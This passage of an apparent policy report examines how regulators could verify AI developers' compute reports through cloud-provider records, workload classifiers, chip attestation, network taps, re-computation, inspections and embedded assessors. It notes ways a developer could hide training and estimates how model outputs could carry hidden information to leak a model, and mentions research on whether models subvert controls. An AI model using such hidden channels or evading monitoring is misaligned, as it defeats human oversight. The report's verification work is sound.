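A trained classifier learns such patterns from labelled examples. Heim and colleagues cite one trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on MIT's Supercloud cluster, which reached 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing among AI workloads from ten model architectures. Other studies of scientific and technical computing achieved similar accuracy, some using only power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did slightly better, but they tested it on a single chip.

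These results may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and they tested only a few hardware configurations. Even 95 per cent accuracy could produce many false reports. Suppose a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 were training runs it had to report. A classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time for both groups would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

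Heim and colleagues therefore suggest using classifiers to check what customers say. The provider would first collect labelled data for each type of cluster large enough to train an advanced model. A customer renting one of these clusters would declare what it planned to run, and the provider would investigate if the classifier's result didn't match the declaration or had low confidence. If there was a false alarm, the provider would question the customer before anyone reported it to a regulator.

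A developer trying to avoid detection could train for a month with each of three providers, so that none recorded enough compute to reach the threshold. Each provider would still see a cluster fast enough to complete the whole run. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total compute.

### Separating rollouts, data generation and customer inference

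Classifiers are much less promising for telling different uses of inference apart. Heim and colleagues rate classification as likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference. They place reinforcement learning in "enhancement", a stage where a developer refines a trained model with a smaller data set. Reflection's Beam model fits that description poorly because its reinforcement learning used more chip-days than its pre-training.

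A classifier that examined each of Beam's machines separately would probably label the ones generating rollouts as inference and the rest as training. To recognise the whole cluster as one training job, the provider would have to notice the new parameters moving from one group of machines to the other.

The table lists clues that a provider might use to distinguish rollouts, data generation and customer inference. These clues follow from how each workload operates, but none of the studies above tested whether they work.

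| Use | Possible clues | What could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Steady work on closely connected chips, with little outside traffic | Other large training runs |
| Rollouts | Inference chips that regularly receive new parameters from training chips | Agents that use the internet during training |
| Data generation | Steady inference with little outside traffic | Internal use, such as long research tasks |
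| Customer inference | Outside traffic that rises and falls during the day | Data generation on spare chips at night |

Combining clues could help a provider infer how a cluster is being used. If the cluster's outside traffic fell by half every night while its power draw stayed the same, the chips would probably be doing something besides serving customers. The provider might ask the developer what it ran overnight.

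But the traffic from customers can be small. At about four bytes per token, the trillion tokens that the invented developer's customers use each day come to 4 terabytes of text, or an average of 46 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry. The provider would therefore have to examine when messages arrived and where they came from, as well as how much data they contained. The developer could hide even this by passing every request through its own servers in another data centre, and it could imitate customer traffic at little cost.

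A cloud provider can give a regulator good evidence of how much compute a developer has available, and often of whether the developer is running a large pre-training job. The regulator would still depend mainly on the developer's own reports to learn how much inference is used for generating training data, for internal work and for serving customers.

### Developers that rent and developers that own

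Even this evidence comes from an independent company only if the developer rents its compute. Epoch AI names the main compute suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parent companies' chips.

| Developer | Estimated H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
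| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |

By these estimates, nearly half of the four developers' capacity had no independent provider. A law that relied on outside cloud companies would miss that capacity, and it would give developers that use those companies a reason to buy their own chips.

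Google has to divide its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, so it probably keeps many of the records that an outside provider would. Heim and colleagues want to extend providers' duties to such companies. Regulators could then request those records, but the same management would control both the records and DeepMind's own report. Outsiders may become able to see some of Meta's compute use, because Meta agreed in late 2025 to rent capacity from CoreWeave and Google, among others. Epoch AI thinks little or none of that capacity was in use by the end of that year.

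Each of OpenAI's suppliers sees only the chips it rents to OpenAI, so a regulator would have to combine their records to check OpenAI's total. Some suppliers also rent chips from one another. Epoch AI infers that Microsoft accounted for 45 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 and OpenAI for 20 per cent. If Microsoft used some of the chips it rents from CoreWeave to serve another company, CoreWeave's records might list only Microsoft as the customer. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the January 2024 proposal ignored how access to customer information works in the industry.

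Some of these suppliers have conflicts of interest. Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. They could benefit from knowing when Anthropic is preparing a large training run, which gives Anthropic a reason to limit what they can see. A supplier that depends on one customer for much of its revenue might also hesitate to report that customer.

### Objections to using providers as overseers

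Monitoring chips raises fewer privacy problems than reading customers' requests, because chip counts and hours describe companies rather than people. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep detailed records private unless the law requires disclosure, and report regularly only on very large training runs. But detailed measurements from inside a machine can reveal something about the data it processes. Separating kinds of inference would make this worse, since the timing and origin of messages can reveal who uses a service and when. Requiring providers to report only chips, hours and a broad workload type would avoid most of this intrusion and lose little useful information, because the finer categories are so unreliable.

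Trade secrets are harder to protect. The size and date of a training run can reveal a developer's plans, and traffic between machines might show how the developer splits a model across them. The provider already has much of this information, so the added risk comes mainly from storing it for longer, analysing it and sharing it with a government. Regulators could reduce the risk by collecting only each workload's type and total compute. They could also bar providers that develop their own models from using the records for anything other than reporting.

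The i2Coalition complained that the 2024 proposal did not coherently define the services it covered and gave too little detail on what counted as an adequate identity check. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt compliance practices that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years. Heim and colleagues argue that few customers use enough compute to matter. That is a good answer to concerns about the compliance burden of a rule limited to large clusters, but not of the identity checks proposed in 2024, which extended to ordinary foreign accounts.

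The November rule has already affected the cloud business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. This figure is a poor measure of the cost of checking customers, because the rule is meant to make companies turn some business away.

The remaining objection is that customers will move. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train models in China and run them abroad. Inference is easier than training to divide among small sites. With a model the size of the invented developer's, 760 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation could generate about 32 billion tokens a day, and several unlinked data centres could each provide that much without a licence. SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about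 a million chips if they were all H100s and the figure covered only computing equipment. US regulators would have little hope of obtaining records from the companies that run them.

The United States can partly answer this objection for export controls, because the November rule applies to the chips worldwide, even after a foreign company builds them into its own equipment. A reporting duty that applied only to American cloud providers would be easier to escape. Heim and colleagues think that several countries would need to adopt a reporting system, and that their governments would want assurances about privacy and about who could see records from data centres around the world.

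## How a compute report could be checked

An overseer can begin checking a compute report by adding up the compute a developer reports for each use. The total should be about as much as the developer's chips could have performed, and a cloud provider or an inspector can supply the number of chips.

### Comparing the ledger with the fleet

Suppose that the invented developer has 10,000 H100s, each with a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second. At full speed they would perform 3.12×10^26 FLOP in a year. (The company would need nearly three times as many chips if its inference reached only 10 per cent utilisation, as in earlier examples. Here training and inference run at similar utilisation.)

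| Average utilisation | FLOP the fleet performs in a year | Compared with the ledger's 1.02×10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25×10^26 | 2.3×10^25 is missing from the ledger |
| 33% | 1.02×10^26 | The totals match |
| 30% | 9.4×10^25 | The ledger contains 8×10^24 more than the chips could do |

Each percentage point of utilisation equals 3.1×10^24 FLOP, so four points come to about 1.25×10^25, slightly more than the 1.16×10^25 FLOP the developer has to count as training under the EU's rule. Outside analysts assume anywhere from 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in ordinary training, so an overseer who knew only the number of chips couldn't tell a complete ledger from one that left out a second training effort of the same size. For real fleets, even the number of chips is often uncertain.

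The comparison would still expose a gross error, such as a ledger that accounts for only a third of the computation the chips probably performed. But even an overseer who knew the exact utilisation could not use the total to confirm the split by purpose. If the developer listed its 2×10^24 FLOP of data generation under internal use, the total would stay the same, but its training count would drop to 9.6×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

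Counting chip-hours avoids part of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which a data centre lists what its chips did, so it can show that too few hours were left for a prohibited training run. The invented developer's fleet has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, whatever its utilisation, and each should belong to a job or to idle time.

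The overseer would still have to check whether each job needed all the hours assigned to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using power meters and other sensors to look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or chips that draw more power than the declared work requires. This depends on predicting how fast a given job should run on a given cluster, which the paper lists as an open research problem. To be useful here, predictions would need to be accurate to well within four percentage points.

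### Listed jobs and missing jobs

Baker and colleagues separate checking the work a developer declares from looking for work it has left out. For declared work, an overseer has to establish that each job ran as described and complied with the rules. For undeclared work, the overseer has to establish that the developer has left out nothing large at the known data centres and has no large clusters elsewhere. The whole check is about as strong as its weakest part.

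Their survey is about agreements between rival states and covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller workloads can matter in a compute report. The invented developer's data generation would occupy only about 800 of the company's H100s for ninety days, yet it takes the company's model over the EU threshold.

A national regulator can demand records, send inspectors and penalise false statements, and a company has fewer means of resisting than a state. Some methods too weak to support a treaty could therefore be good enough for a domestic reporting law.

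### Signed records from the chips

Attestation uses evidence from the chips themselves. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, and a secret key inside the chip lets that software sign messages that others can't forge. Baker and colleagues propose having this software sign a certificate for every job, recording which code, model and data produced the result. An overseer could then compare the certificates with the developer's ledger.

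If the certificates were reliable, they would distinguish training from inference better than any other method, because only training code changes a model's parameters. They could also link a generation job to the training job that used its output. Generated text that the developer rejected would not appear in the training job, so the overseer would also need the certificate for the job that selected the data.

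The overseer has to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. This is a smaller problem for an American regulator checking a developer that rents Nvidia chips than for two governments that distrust each other's suppliers. The problem is also harder to solve at Google, which designs its own TPUs and would in effect be vouching for its own report.

Parts of this technology already exist. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, and developers have published code for a limited version of job certificates. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. But nobody has shown that certificates can cover everything a large cluster does.

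The security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after making a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms in the inference survey adequate against the most capable states.

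### Recording a cluster's traffic

An overseer who doesn't trust the chips can watch the cables instead. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The device standardises the timing and technical labels of each message, so that they cannot easily carry hidden information.
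2. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short code that works as a fingerprint. Any change to the contents changes the hash, and nobody can calculate the contents from the hash.
3. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the original data.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the hashes agree.

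Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them. Both sides still have to rely on physical security to ensure that no data leaves by another route.

The fingerprints would be most useful for checking external use, because customers' requests and the answers to them cross the boundary of the data centre. An auditor could use them to confirm the 7.3×10^25 FLOP that the hypothetical developer reports for serving customers, the largest entry in its ledger. A company can generate synthetic data and train on it inside the data centre, so taps at the boundary do not distinguish training from internal inference.

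Taps between the machines inside a cluster could do that, since chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. Baker and colleagues treat such taps as a separate layer of checking. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and researchers do not yet know how to confirm from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

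Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device, but they estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far less than the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries. Other researchers have built similar filters that work at that higher speed, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of network taps to record trades.

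Their main unsolved problem is that ordinary model outputs could contain hidden information. They estimate a worst case of about 0.1 bits per token. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving a building. It matters less for a compute report, which has to account for the work whether or not the results leave.

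### Running sampled jobs again

The secure facility in the fourth step would rely on re-computation, which can also check work that never left the data centre. For training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the overseer picks one interval and repeats it with the declared code and data. A result close to the next saved copy is good evidence that the declared training took place. For inference, the overseer gives the declared model the same prompt and compares the answers.

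An overseer who repeats a job can tell whether it was training or inference, but not what its output was for. A developer could use the same generated text to answer a customer or to train its next model. The overseer would need to compare the text with the developer's training data to find out.

The overseer would need only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, then a random sample of k records includes at least one false record with probability

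1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, an auditor who checks 3,200 samples would have a 96 per cent chance of catching the false reporting. Data generation makes up about 2 per cent of the invented developer's compute, so an auditor who sampled 150 jobs in proportion to their compute would have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. Both calculations assume that the auditor can sample from everything the chips did and can recognise a false record.

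Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the answer slightly. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 test of a check that allowed for such differences, run on an open model with 30 billion parameters. The check limited hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of what the outputs could otherwise carry, and wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 legitimate outputs. They also report that inference can already be repeated exactly on the same hardware with the same software and batch of requests, and that DeepSeek has published code for this with its V4 model.

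For training, Baker and colleagues warn that even if the result matches, the overseer would also have to test whether the declared code and data were genuine. Researchers still have to develop some of those tests.

Both sides also need a place to run the samples. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster, where the overseer supplies and operates the computers while the developer controls what leaves the room. Each side then has to trust only the part it controls. Repeating 1 per cent of the invented developer's work would take about 100 H100s running all year, or $1.75 million at $2 per H100-hour.

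### Network limits and inspections

Regulators could also restrict a cluster so that it is useful only for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128. The chips within a group would have fast connections to one another. The group's link to the outside would be fast enough to carry the text of requests and answers, but too slow for the data that chips exchange when training a large model together.

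Training a model across several groups of chips would require moving far more data between them than serving customers does. If 72 per cent of the invented developer's chips served customers, they would form about 56 such groups, and each group's link would need to carry about 0.8 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. To train across groups, the developer would have to exchange corrections to all the model's parameters, at least 200 gigabytes each time at two bytes per parameter. Each exchange would take nearly three days at 0.8 megabytes a second, or almost seven hours on a link ten times faster, and a large training run needs many thousands of them. A group working alone at 30 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.2×10^24 FLOP in a year, an eighth of the EU threshold.

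A limit like this would also hinder reinforcement learning across groups, because the chips generating rollouts regularly need the model's new parameters. The limit would not stop the chips from generating synthetic data, which is text like any other output. An overseer could therefore rule out most kinds of training on these chips but would need another way to tell generating data from serving customers.

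Scher and Thiergart think companies could probably limit how much data chips exchange by making minor changes to existing equipment. Nobody would have to see the developer's code, but inspectors would need to examine the links between chips and monitor them afterwards. Advances in training across distant sites could weaken the method by reducing how much data the chips have to exchange.

Inspectors could start work before any of the new devices are ready. They can count chips, install cameras and confirm that the chips stay where the developer says they are. This would check the figure of 10,000 in the reconciliation, but a count alone would not show whether the chips were training a model or running one. Inspectors would learn much more if they could also read the records of the program that assigns jobs to machines, which normally show who started each job, how many chips it used and for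 how long.

The developer has to trust inspectors not to steal secrets, and the overseer has to trust them not to miss anything. In nuclear arms control, officials from the inspected country stay with the inspectors throughout a visit. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, if governments have the political will to allow it.

### What staff can tell an overseer

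An engineer who set up a data-generation job usually knows what the data was for, which no sensor can measure. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and government intelligence gathering among their six layers of verification. A regulator could ask the people who built a training data set where the text came from, then compare their answers with the ledger.

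Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware and have a long history in other fields. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. Staff are therefore more likely to reveal a hidden training run, which takes many people, than a misleading ledger entry, which a few people in finance or planning could write. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology.

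Whistleblower programmes need a narrow scope and a confidential place to send reports. Otherwise, employees might have to choose between staying silent and disclosing trade secrets that have nothing to do with compute.

### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently given outsiders a position between that of an inspector and an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), their access is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

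In the announcement, Anthropic cites compute information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. METR may therefore be able to see some compute records. But its task is to assess risk, and Anthropic did not announce an audit of how it divides its compute.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, show how little of the evidence may become public. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the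 redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which could easily include detailed compute figures.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

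Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected alignment tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. The list does not include compute records. Some of the transcripts may be reinforcement-learning rollouts, but they would not show how much compute OpenAI used to produce them. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

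According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Compute accounting is not among their four areas of study.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

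Compute records would help these assessors with the work they already do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some risks depend on whether a company's monitoring covers every place it runs its models. Assessors can't judge that coverage without a complete list of where the models are running. A compute ledger with an entry for each job would provide most of that list.

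Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions whether the assessor METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has only powers that Anthropic could take away. The last point is the most serious for compute reports, because an assessor can compare two sets of records without much personal judgement, but only if the company has to hand over both. A reporting law could give assessors the right to see them.

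### The cost in money and secrecy

The methods place different burdens on a developer, and the cheapest are not always the most intrusive.

| Method | Main burden | What the developer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing totals | Staff time to sort jobs by use | Fleet size and the share of each use |
| Attestation | Better security, perhaps new chips | Very little, if the hardware is secure |
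| Recording traffic | A device on every outside link, and storage | Hashes, plus full data for sampled records inside a secure facility |
| Re-computation | A trusted cluster | Models, code and data inside that cluster |
| Network limits | Less freedom to move chips between uses | The layout of the cluster |
| Inspections | Escorted visits | The location, number and arrangement of chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Staff time and legal protection | What employees know about the subject |

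The direct costs look manageable for a large company. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives needed to store all the output of a 100,000-chip cluster for a year would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Their estimate is deliberately high because it allows 200 bytes per token. At the same rate and prices, the invented developer would spend about €1.3 million on drives to store a year of its customers' tokens, at a trillion a day. At four bytes per token, it would spend about €26,000.

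The auditor would hold only hashes, but the developer would have to keep the text behind them until the auditor had finished sampling. Keeping that text raises more concern about customers' privacy than about storage costs. Providers would not necessarily have to keep it longer than they usually do, because an auditor who drew samples every week could let the developer delete it within a month. Customers whose data the developer has agreed not to keep would have to accept a short delay before deletion, or the auditor would have to check their requests in another way.

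Re-computation would put a developer's most valuable secrets, including its models and training methods, in one place. Baker and colleagues propose letting only a small amount of information leave the trusted cluster, such as whether a job passed. A system for inspecting every major AI project could also concentrate power and information, so they want to limit checks to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

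A regulator could get much of the benefit with less exposure when checking a company's annual compute report. An assessor who already works inside the company could compare the ledger with the company's job records and the cloud providers' bills, then closely examine a random sample of large inference jobs. The public would need to see only the share of chip-hours that the assessor could not match to a reported use. Under the current agreements, a developer could ask for even that figure to be redacted, so a reporting law would have to guarantee its publication.
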